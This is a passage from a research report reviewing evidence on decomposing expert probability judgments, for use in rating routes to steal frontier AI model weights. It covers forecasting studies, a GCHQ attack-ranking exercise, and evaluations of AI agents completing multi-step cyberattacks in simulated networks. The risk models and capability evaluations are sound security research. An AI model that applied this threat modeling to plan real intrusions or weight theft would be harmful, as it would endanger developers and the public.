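MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that decomposition works mainly because people have little feeling for very large numbers. They first reanalyzed the 1975 data and those from a 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. For six problems in the 1988 study with very large answers on which people disagreed widely, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 99 and decomposed estimates by a factor of 3. For five problems with smaller answers and less disagreement, direct estimates were more accurate, with errors of a factor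 of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for decomposed estimates.

MacGregor and Armstrong ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a University of Oregon newspaper. The table gives geometric mean error ratios for the experiment's ten problems. The answers to the first six have at least seven digits.

| Quantity | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
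| Bushels of wheat the world produces per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
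| US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved five of the six estimates of large quantities and worsened three of the four estimates of small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on large quantities as about twentyfold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The differences for shoes and pants could easily be due to chance.

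The estimate for Argentine immigrants shows how decomposition can fail. People found each part as hard to estimate as the answer, and their errors in the parts were not independent. Their median figure for one part, the US population, was wrong by a factor of almost two. MacGregor warns in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

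A panel can avoid some of these errors by looking up any part that has a known value. In *Divide and Conquer?*, a study of the accuracy and calibration of people's probability distributions, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) gave participants the US population instead of asking them to guess it. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, those participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong also cite a 1993 experiment by Hora, Dodd and Hora in which decomposition improved estimates of three quantities with at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's annual sales in Hawaii.

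MacGregor and Armstrong recommend using decomposition only when people are unsure of the answer, the number is likely to be extreme, and estimates vary less with decomposition than without it. The last condition would have ruled out decomposition for car accidents, where it helped most. The direct answers varied less in proportional terms than the decomposed ones, but most were far too low. The middle half lay between about 100,000 and 1.5 million, while the true figure was 24.1 million. Close agreement among experts on a holistic rating is therefore a poor reason to skip decomposition.

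Decomposition only slightly improved how well people judged their own accuracy. Those who answered directly expected 39 percent of their estimates to be within 10 percent of the truth, but 11 percent were. Those who used decomposition expected 33 percent, but 9 percent were. The gap between expected and actual accuracy was slightly smaller with decomposition because people were less confident.

It is unclear which probabilities count as extreme numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that very small values, such as a one in 100 million chance of dying of botulism, may be as hard to judge as very large ones. An amateur's chance of stealing weights from a well-defended developer could be small enough to pose this problem. A capable state's chance might be 20 or 30 percent, which people can picture directly, so these experiments give less reason to expect decomposition to improve that estimate.

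### Work time

Software developers often estimate a project by adding up the hours for its parts. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) compared this bottom-up method with a top-down estimate of the whole project. The study used seven teams at the Norwegian branch of an international consultancy, each with a project manager and one or two developers. Every team estimated two of the company's real projects, which had taken 1,340 and 766 hours, using a different method for each.

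The bottom-up estimates missed the actual hours by an average of 23 percent on the larger project and 31 percent on the smaller one. The top-down estimates missed by an average of 45 and 55 percent. Five of the seven teams came closer with the bottom-up method. The other two were the only teams that remembered a similar project and how long it had taken, and their top-down estimates each missed by 12 percent. The other five teams' top-down estimates missed by an average of 67 percent.

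A holistic judgment can be very accurate if the expert remembers a close precedent. Without one, most of Jørgensen's teams estimated parts of the project or relied on gut feeling. Experts who rate weight theft will usually lack a close precedent.

The comparison was slightly uneven because teams had about 90 minutes for the bottom-up estimate and 60 for the top-down one, and they were more used to working bottom-up. Jørgensen also cites a study by Moløkken in which the professionals who worked bottom-up were more overoptimistic. Errors also matter less when adding hours than when multiplying probabilities, since an error in one activity does not change the effect of the others.

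Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students how long their own projects would take, both as a whole and task by task. According to Jørgensen, decomposition improved accuracy in only one of their two experiments. It did not improve the students' ranges, which were much too narrow, with almost half of the actual times falling in the outermost 1 percent tails. Training in estimation did not help either, but a procedure that encouraged generous upper and lower limits did.

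Jørgensen's teams were also overconfident in their ranges. On average, they gave a range an 86 percent chance of containing the actual hours, but only 43 percent of the ranges did, whichever method the teams used. If security experts are similarly overconfident, asking them for a range at each stage will not by itself produce a realistic range for the route.

### When decomposition should reduce error

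Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out mathematically when splitting a probability question into parts should help. They modeled random error in people's answers, such as when someone says 40 percent one day and 50 percent the next. The error of the combined estimate depends on the errors of its parts, and an analyst can compare it with the error of a direct answer.

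The usual method in this research is to split a question by a related event. An expert unsure how likely a theft is might first consider whether the company monitors its network:

P(theft) = P(theft, given monitoring) × P(monitoring) + P(theft, given no monitoring) × P(no monitoring)

Suppose the expert gives the theft a 30 percent chance with monitoring and a 60 percent chance without it, and sees a 50 percent chance that monitoring is in place. The combined estimate is 45 percent. If each of the three answers has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the combined estimate has one of about 8 points. It is more reliable than a direct answer with a 10-point error because it averages the two conditional answers, whose errors partly cancel.

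An analyst can also split the question by more than two events. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (Andradottir and Bier, 1997) examines how the number of events affects precision. More events give more answers to average, but the panel also has to imagine rarer and less familiar situations.

Multiplying the stages of an attack works differently. When the stage errors are small and independent, the proportional error of the route follows approximately from those of the stages:

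(route error ÷ route estimate)² ≈ sum of (stage error ÷ stage estimate)²

In the earlier example, the stage estimates were 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, giving a route estimate of 11 percent. A random error of 10 points at each stage produces an error of about 4 points in the route estimate, or 37 percent of its value. Decomposition would therefore reduce random error only if the expert's direct answer varied by more than 4 points. If the four errors always went in the same direction, the error in the route estimate would roughly double to 8 points.

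This calculation leaves out bias, such as a tendency to underrate attackers at every stage.

### General probability questions

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher tested the averaging method in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions with probabilities, both directly and through conditional estimates for a related event. The researchers had the students answer the questionnaire more than once to see how much their answers varied, and measured accuracy with a quadratic score similar to the Brier score.

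The answers calculated from conditional estimates were more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to less random error and fewer overly extreme probabilities. Both benefits are consistent with using a weighted average, which always lies between the conditional estimates that go into it. A product of stage estimates can fall outside their range. The experiments are therefore good evidence for averaging over possible situations, such as different types of attacker, but only weak evidence for multiplying estimates along a route.

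Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, tested a method closer to the chain rule. They asked 36 people to forecast real events, including compound ones, and to estimate the probabilities of the separate events and the relevant conditional probabilities. They then calculated a forecast for each compound event from these estimates. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the holistic ones and no better at separating events that happened from those that did not.

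Wright and colleagues expected people to have more trouble with compound events than with simple ones, but found very little difference. They concluded that people may judge a complex event as well directly as by decomposing it. The forecasters had no special training, and the study found that decomposition didn't help, but not that it did harm. Panels may also do better to ask for probabilities than for odds, because 29 of the 36 people were better calibrated when they gave probabilities.

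### Forecasting an adversary's decision

In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) tested a method meant for security and other questions. It splits the question of whether an adversary will act into what the adversary stands to gain and how likely the action is to succeed.

In April 2019, 96 people in Spain came to a laboratory in four sessions of 24. They forecast whether, in the next 30 days, British prime minister Theresa May would ask for elections, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and the tennis player Rafael Nadal would take part in a hard-court competition. Part of their pay depended on how accurate their forecasts were. For each question they did four tasks, choosing probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points:

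1. Forecast directly whether the person would act.
2. Estimate the lowest chance of success at which the person would be willing to act.
3. Estimate the person's actual chance of success.
4. Forecast again whether the person would act.

The second task measures how attractive doing nothing is to the adversary. If success is worth 1 to the adversary and failure 0, an adversary who needs at least a 60 percent chance of success must value the status quo at 0.6. Gomez and colleagues used four rules to calculate a forecast from the answers to the second and third tasks. In the table, *m* is the minimum chance of success the adversary would accept and *s* is the estimated chance of success. The last column shows the forecast if *m* is 60 percent and *s* is 80 percent.

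| Rule | Probability that the adversary acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 100% if *s* > *m*, 50% if they are equal, 0% if *s* < *m* | 100% |
| Axiomatic random utility | *s* ÷ (*s* + *m*) | 57% |
| Multinomial logit | eˢ ÷ (eˢ + eᵐ) | 55% |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Φ((*s* − *m*) ÷ σ²) | 66% if σ² is 0.5 |

The expected utility rule assumes that the forecaster knows *s* and *m* exactly and that the adversary always takes the better option. The next two rules allow for some randomness in the adversary's choice. In the last rule, the cumulative normal distribution Φ turns the difference into a probability, and σ² represents the forecaster's uncertainty. Gomez and colleagues set σ² higher for people who said they knew little about the subject, which moves those people's forecasts closer to 50 percent.

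In about 30 percent of cases, a participant's first forecast was on the opposite side of 50 percent from the probability implied by their own component estimates. Almost two-thirds of participants showed this inconsistency at least once.

Three of the rules gave better Brier scores than the direct forecasts, with little difference among them. The expected utility rule did worse. The three better rules tended to improve the scores of weak forecasters and worsen those of the best, and both effects were strongest with the logit rule. About half of the calculated forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent.

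The experiment had 288 direct forecasts but only three outcomes. If the component questions happened to lead most people toward the right answer about Nadal, for example, the method would look good for nearly everyone. Gomez and colleagues report 95 percent credible intervals for the differences, but more answers to the same three questions cannot show how well the rules would do on other questions.

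Another possible explanation for the rules' success is simpler: most of them give cautious forecasts. All four give a probability above 50 percent when *s* is higher than *m* and below 50 percent when *s* is lower. From the same component estimates, they therefore make the same prediction about whether the person will act and differ only in how confident the forecast is. The rule with the most confident forecasts did worse than the direct forecasts, while the three cautious rules did better. The logit rule is especially cautious because *s* and *m* must both be between 0 and 1, which keeps its forecasts between 27 and 73 percent.

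Forecasters can produce the pattern that Gomez and colleagues found just by giving more cautious answers, closer to 50 percent. Suppose a weak forecaster always answers 20 or 80 percent and is on the right side of 50 percent half the time. Moving every answer to 40 or 60 percent improves the average Brier score from 0.34 to 0.26, although the forecaster has learned nothing about the adversary. The same change would worsen the score of a strong forecaster, who is on the right side nine times in ten, from 0.10 to 0.18.

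A fairer test would move the direct forecasts toward 50 percent by a similar amount and check whether the rules still did better. Gomez and colleagues do not report this comparison. They report a score of 0.194 for the average of the calculated forecasts of participants who had been consistent on all three questions, but selecting those participants or averaging their forecasts could have improved the score, apart from any effect of the rule.

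### Does decomposition only make people think longer?

People who answer several questions about a subject usually spend more time on it than people who answer one. Any gain in accuracy could therefore come mostly from the extra thought, rather than from decomposing the question or from the rule used to combine the answers.

The fourth task in Gomez and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this explanation. After estimating *m* and *s*, 69 percent of participants kept their direct forecasts. When participants revised a forecast, the Brier score improved by an average of 0.05, without any rule to combine the parts. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the question without estimating the components, so the component questions may not have been necessary.

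Jørgensen's teams also had 50 percent more time for the bottom-up estimate than for the top-down one. They spent 49 percent of the bottom-up discussion on understanding the project, compared with 31 percent of the top-down discussion. Decomposition made them study the specification more closely, and some of the gain in accuracy may have come from that closer study.

Armstrong and colleagues' third group comes closest to controlling for time. The researchers told its members to use the full 15 minutes, whether they had the direct or the decomposed version. They had told the first group only that the task would take less than 15 minutes. Decomposition reduced the typical error for tobacco by a factor of 49 in the first group but only 1.6 in the third, where the direct estimates were far better. The remaining advantage suggests that time does not fully explain the benefit of decomposition. But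 the groups also differed in other ways, including the wording and order of the questions, and the third group's decomposed estimates for tobacco were worse than the first's.

Lawrence and colleagues (2006) found surprisingly little research on decomposition from the previous 25 years. Only a few studies had compared its accuracy with that of holistic forecasts by a control group. In one, by Edmundson, people forecast a series of figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. In another, forecasters did better when they estimated the effects of several special events one at a time. Lawrence and colleagues wrote that many other proposals for decomposition rested on "an act of faith" or on the fact that it leaves a record of the forecaster's reasoning. Such a record helps others criticize a rating but does not make it more accurate.

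The pseudonymous writer niplav (2024), who quotes this review, objected that splitting up a series of sales figures is very different from multiplying the probabilities of events, and at first considered the evidence for multiplying probabilities weak. To test the method, niplav gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training. One prompt asked only for a probability. Another told the model to list conditions that were together necessary and sufficient for the event, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply the results.

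The decomposed forecasts did better, with an average log score of −0.206 against −0.439 for the direct forecasts. The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what actually happened, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent gives −0.69. The two averages are equivalent to giving what happened a probability of 81 percent and 64 percent. The result surprised niplav, who had given the direct forecasts a 75 percent chance of doing better on the grounds that multiplication could push probabilities too close to zero, as in the multiple-stage fallacy.

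After the test, niplav still suspected that multiplication has this effect, but thought the benefit of deeper thinking outweighed it. The test can't separate the two, because only one of the prompts let the model write out any reasoning. A better comparison would ask the model to think step by step without telling it how, and niplav gave a 55 percent chance that this would beat decomposition. The result could also depend on the mix of questions, because a method that lowers probabilities does well if most of the events don't happen. Newer models usually reason before they answer, so asking one directly would be a harder baseline to beat.

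A panel's best procedure depends on why decomposition improves accuracy. If it helps by making experts think longer, they could discuss the stages in detail and then give one holistic rating, which would avoid compounding errors across stages. If the arithmetic helps, they need to multiply their stage estimates. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group the stage questions and another the same amount of time to write down reasons for a single rating.

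### How closely the tasks resemble an attack route

The experiments differ in how their parts combine, which affects how much they can say about weight theft.

| Experiment | How the parts combine | Main difference from rating an attack route |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues; MacGregor and Armstrong | Mostly by multiplication | The parts are quantities, and people know some of them fairly well |
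| Jørgensen; Connolly and Dean | Addition | A failure in one part does not end the project |
| Kleinmuntz and colleagues | Weighted average | The parts are alternative situations, not successive obstacles |
| Wright and colleagues | Probabilities and conditional probabilities | The forecasters were untrained and the events were not stages of an attack |
| Gomez and colleagues | Comparison of two estimates | The question is whether someone acts, not whether they succeed |
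| niplav | Product of conditional probabilities | An AI model made the forecasts |

The question about high school dropouts has almost the same structure as a theft route, because each percentage applies only to the people remaining after the previous step, like a conditional estimate for a stage. Decomposition more than halved the typical error in two of the three groups and made no real difference in the third. But the students could draw on their own schooling at every step, whereas few security experts have comparable experience of what happens after an intruder reaches a frontier developer's storage.

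Wright and colleagues and niplav both calculated the chance of a compound event from conditional probabilities, but they got different results. Wright and colleagues' result is more relevant to a panel of human experts, because people made both the direct and the calculated forecasts. In niplav's test, the direct forecasts came from a model that could not write out its reasoning, and an expert on a panel would not work that way.

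Gomez and colleagues' method fits a different part of the problem, the attacker's willingness to go ahead. A panel that estimates willingness separately from the stages of the attack could ask what chance of success a criminal group or a state would require before trying. It could then compare that with the estimated chance of success to get the probability of an attempt.

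## Do ratings of the steps predict the whole attack?

In an exercise at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, security experts judged both whole attacks and their parts. *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators* (Miller, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) uses their answers to test whether ratings of the parts predict how an expert ranks the attacks. The ratings predicted most experts' rankings fairly well. But nobody carried out the attacks, so the exercise can't show whether judging the parts or judging the whole was more accurate. Testing that requires measured outcomes, which are much easier to collect from AI agents than from human attackers.

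### The GCHQ exercise

GCHQ selected 39 experienced people from government and industry, including software architects, vulnerability researchers and penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission. Senior technical staff described to them a typical government computer system with core services, offices, remote sites and mobile access. The staff also presented ten attacks on the system and listed the security components, such as firewalls and anti-virus software, that each attack had to defeat. There were 26 components in all. One attack had to defeat a single component, and the longest eight.

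The experts worked in silence at separate desks. They first made a holistic judgment, ranking the ten attacks by how difficult each would be to complete unnoticed. They then rated how difficult each component would be to defeat, from 0 to 100, and answered questions about its characteristics, such as whether an attacker could find a public tool to help. The scale had no fixed meaning, so multiplying the ratings would not have given a probability.

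Technical experts at GCHQ suspected that the hardest component largely determines how difficult an attack is. But scoring each attack by its hardest component alone produced too many ties, because many attacks share components. One component appears in six of the ten attacks, so an expert who rated it the hardest in all six would have given them the same score.

Miller and colleagues therefore used an ordered weighted average. An analyst sorts the ratings of an attack's components from hardest to easiest, multiplies each rating by the weight for its position, and adds the results. The weights sum to 1. Each weight is tied to a position in that order, not to a particular component, so the largest weight can always go to whichever component is hardest.

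One expert rated the five components of an attack at 70, 40, 40, 25 and 20.5. With the weights that Miller and colleagues chose as an illustration, the attack's score is

0.33 × 70 + 0.27 × 40 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.13 × 25 + 0.07 × 20.5 = 46.6

The ordinary average of the five ratings is 39.1. Putting all the weight on the first position would give 70, the rating of the hardest component.

Miller and colleagues fitted the weights with a search program that tried many sets and favored those whose rankings came closest to the experts' own. They measured closeness with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In all 30 runs of the search, at least 92 percent of the weight went to the hardest component. With one set of fitted weights, the attack in the example would score 68, almost the same as its hardest component alone.

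They also divided the experts into two halves, fitted a rule to each half and applied it to the other.

| Experts used to fit the rule | Weight on the hardest component | Average correlation, same experts | Average correlation, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 | At least 92% | 0.62 | – |
| Even-numbered | 89% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Odd-numbered | 79% | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The rules worked reasonably well on the other half of the experts. But both halves had judged the same ten attacks, so the test shows that a rule can work for new experts but doesn't show whether it works for new attacks. The 92 percent weight is also less certain than 30 runs might suggest, because the runs repeated the search on the same answers. Fitting the rule to the odd-numbered experts alone reduced the weight to 79 percent.

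### Rankings rebuilt from characteristics

Miller and colleagues then calculated the component ratings themselves from the experts' answers about characteristics. The experts answered seven questions about each component that the attacker had to compromise. The fitted rule gave 40 percent of the weight to the attack's inherent difficulty and 22 percent to the likelihood that a public tool would help. Most of the rest went to how easily the attack would go unnoticed and how often public reports describe such attacks. The calculated ratings correlated at 0.79 with the experts' own. Part of that agreement may come from the wording, since Miller and colleagues note that experts may not have distinguished "inherent" from "overall" difficulty.

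The method worked much less well for components that the attacker only had to evade. There were three questions about these, and the correlation was 0.23. The experts' answers on how complex or mature a defense was had almost no relation to how hard they thought it was to evade.

Miller and colleagues ranked the attacks by their calculated component ratings, and these rankings correlated with the experts' own at 0.56 on average. A correlation of that size usually means two rankings put about 70 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlations for individual experts ranged from 0.96 to −0.43. A panel that replaced holistic rankings with calculated ones would therefore closely match some members' rankings and partly reverse those of at least one.

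### Consistency and accuracy

Miller and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. They also suggest that the consistency between ratings and rankings is some evidence that the experts had real expertise. The consistency makes random answers unlikely, but a rule fitted to the experts' holistic rankings would also reproduce any mistake the experts shared.

Like the hardest-stage rule, the fitted rule gives almost no weight to the number of obstacles. If an expert rated every component at 40, the attack with one component would score 38 and the attack with eight would score 40. By contrast, if the attacker had an independent 70 percent chance of defeating each component, the product rule would give the shorter attack a 70 percent chance of success and the longer one a 6 percent chance.

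One explanation is that the experts neglected the length of an attack when they ranked it. If they gave most of the weight to the least likely step, as the students in Nilsson and colleagues' marble experiment seemed to, their holistic rankings made long attacks look too easy.

Another explanation is that one component was much harder than the rest in most of the attacks. If an attacker's chances against four components are 95, 95, 90 and 10 percent, the product is 8 percent, close to the 10 percent for the hardest component. Experts who multiplied perfectly would still rank attacks mostly by their hardest component, and the search program would give that component most of the weight. Miller and colleagues did not compare the ordered weighted average with a product, so their results fit either explanation. A panel could test the two explanations by asking experts to compare a short attack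 with a long one, where the hardest component is equally difficult in both.

### Checking a model against other experts

*The Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm, 2013) presented CySeMoL, software that calculates the probability that attacks on an organization's computer systems will succeed. According to *A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2014), users describe only the organization's assets and how these connect, because the software already contains figures for how attacks and defenses affect each other. Users therefore don't estimate any stages of an attack.

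Many such figures have to come from experts. In *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) used a structured technique to combine expert judgments about attacks that run code on someone else's machine, because no quantitative data existed on how difficult the attacks were or how well defenses worked against them.

The developers tested CySeMoL on whole systems with a form of Turing test, in which judges assessed answers without knowing whether a person or the software had produced them. CySeMoL's assessments were about as reasonable and correct as a security professional's. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* describes the same kind of test of CySeMoL's successor, using a model of a real industrial control system.

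This is some evidence that estimates for individual steps can add up to a believable assessment of a whole system. It also suggests that experts could estimate common steps once and a panel could reuse the figures for many companies. But the judges could rely only on their own expertise to decide what was correct, so they could miss mistakes that experts generally share.

### Checking estimates against attacks

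Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, compared expert estimates with what happened in a cyber defense exercise. Fifteen participants completed a questionnaire about three conditions that could affect whether an attacker can run code on a remote machine: a form of memory protection, the attacker's access, and the severity of the flaws the attacker could use. The exercise fixed the other relevant conditions, so the experts didn't have to imagine an average company. They considered access the most important condition, according to an earlier account of the survey, *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2011).

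The estimates were fairly inaccurate compared with the attacks in the exercise, though giving more weight to the better experts seemed to help. This is discouraging for decomposition, because the question was narrow and the experts knew the setting. It does not show that holistic judgment would have done better, since the questionnaire covered only one kind of step, not the chance that a whole operation would succeed.

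Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, measured attack success directly. They scanned test machines for flaws and chose ready-made attack programs based on the results. Of their 1,223 attempts, eight (0.7 percent) succeeded. They concluded that such attacks were still too complicated for novices who could not adapt their tools.

That rate is hard to turn into a stage estimate because the attempts weren't independent. All eight successes came from the same program, so an attacker's chances depended mainly on whether the target had the one flaw it exploited. If the attempts had been independent, a hundred of them at 0.7 percent each would have succeeded at least once about half the time. The figure is probably also out of date. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI models attacking a test network had built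 and repaired their own tools (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A novice with such a model might no longer face the obstacle that stopped most of the 2017 attempts.

### Milestones for AI agents

AI agents are language models that can use tools and carry out many steps on their own. Researchers can give an agent the same task a hundred times and compare its success at each step with its success at the whole task. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method for doing this in 2024. Evaluators divide a task into milestones and start the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones. They then multiply the success rates, which applies the chain rule to measurements instead of judgments.

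The method is useful when success is rare. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of passing each of four milestones and so completes the task 0.8 percent of the time. In 100 full attempts, it has a 44 percent chance of never succeeding, in which case the evaluators would learn little. With 100 attempts at each milestone, it would pass each one about 30 times, and the product of the four pass rates would typically be within about a third of the true success rate.

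In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems. They mostly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before. For each task, they ran 100 full attempts and 100 attempts at each milestone.

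They graded the full attempts in two ways. When they counted an attempt as successful only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone in the right order, the true success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5 percent confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When they looked only at the final answer, it fell outside the interval for seven, and the milestone method consistently underestimated success because agents were finding correct answers by paths that didn't pass through every milestone.

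The arithmetic was sound in both cases, but the assumption that every success passes through the listed steps was wrong. Theft resembles the second kind of grading, since a thief needs only a usable copy of the weights. The size of the error could differ for an attack on a network, where some barriers are unavoidable.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a method in which a human expert helps an agent through a task that it can't finish alone. At each step, the expert looks through the agent's possible next actions, starting with the one it considers most probable, and picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the action in position *i*, the step counts as having a probability of

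1 ÷ (*i* × (*i* + 1))

The evaluators multiply these figures to estimate how often the agent would succeed without help. A step counts as only 50 percent even when the expert accepts the agent's top choice, so an agent that needed no correction in ten steps would get an estimate of 0.1 percent. The method severely underestimated success on every task, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. This is an extreme example of the error that can result when no step is ever given a high probability.

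Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make weak evidence look strong. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a 2026 paper on certifying the risk from AI agents, revisits a task that Phuong and colleagues had divided into four milestones. Two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten unaided attempts at each milestone. From these 40 failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance of completing the whole task. By the same statistical approach, 40 failed attempts at the whole task would have given an upper limit of about 9 percent. The much lower figure is valid only if the four milestones are unavoidable and the prepared starting points resemble the situations an agent would reach by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* questions both assumptions.

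### Steps and full completions in simulated networks

AISI tests agents in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one with a 32-step attack on a company network and one with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the company network range, The Last Ones. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial-access stage of a theft route.

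AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The three successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

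The average number of steps an agent completes is a poor guide to how often the whole attack works. In a 32-step attack, an agent that always stops halfway averages 16 steps and never succeeds. An agent that finishes half its attempts and fails the rest before completing a step also averages 16, but it succeeds 50 percent of the time.

The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts but the 7-step industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. If all the steps within a range were equally hard, the success rate per step would be 98 percent in the longer range and 84 percent in the shorter one. A step is whatever the designers decided to count as one, so a panel can't apply a standard success rate per step to routes that different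 people have divided into steps.

Performance on early steps doesn't reliably predict performance on later ones either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with models available only through their developers. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could no longer keep a long operation organized. Rating each step in isolation would miss the second problem.

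### Single tasks and whole attacks

AISI also gives models shorter, separate tasks that test particular skills. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71 percent of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 69 percent. At that time, GPT-5.5 was reported to have completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported 3 of 10.

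Someone who knew only the task results could have badly underestimated these models. An agent with a 70 percent chance at each of 32 steps, and only one try at each, would finish about 1 attempt in 90,000. But the steps in the range are probably easier than expert-level tasks, and an agent that fails can try something else before its budget runs out.

Tests on single tasks can also overstate a model's ability. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, writes in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. Its benchmark uses attack trees to represent what each step requires and how the steps depend on one another, but the result comes from having the model attempt the whole scenario.

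AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models completed the range in every finished run, with the safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never completed it.

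| Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The two models would be rated equal on completion rates alone. In a real theft, the difference in time could matter because defenders have longer to notice a slower attack.

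The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was much smaller on single tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Rating each model by its hardest type of task would give them almost equal scores, 51 and 52 percent. Multiplying the success rates across tasks would separate them far more clearly. In an attack with ten network tasks and ten tasks involving flaws, all independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed 11 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra every time. This comparison is only suggestive, because Zero Energy may not require the kind of evasion that Irregular measured, and Irregular's tasks are not the steps of AISI's range.

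The choice of rule also depends on how success varies across tasks, which the averages don't show. An agent that scores 85 percent might have an 85 percent chance at every task, or it might always solve most tasks and never solve the others. In the second case, an attack that included a step the agent can never do would always fail, however easy the other steps were, and the hardest-step rule would predict the result exactly. A panel that rates a weight-theft route therefore needs estimates for the particular obstacles at the target, because the average for a type of obstacle can be high even when the target has one that the attacker cannot pass.

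## What did a full stage-by-stage model require and produce?

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, published a full stage-by-stage model of cyberattacks in December 2025. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much damage nine kinds of attack do each year and how much more they would do if the attackers had AI. The scenarios use RAND's attacker classes and range from phishing by amateurs (OC1) to espionage by a leading state (OC5). None is about weight theft, but the espionage scenario comes close.

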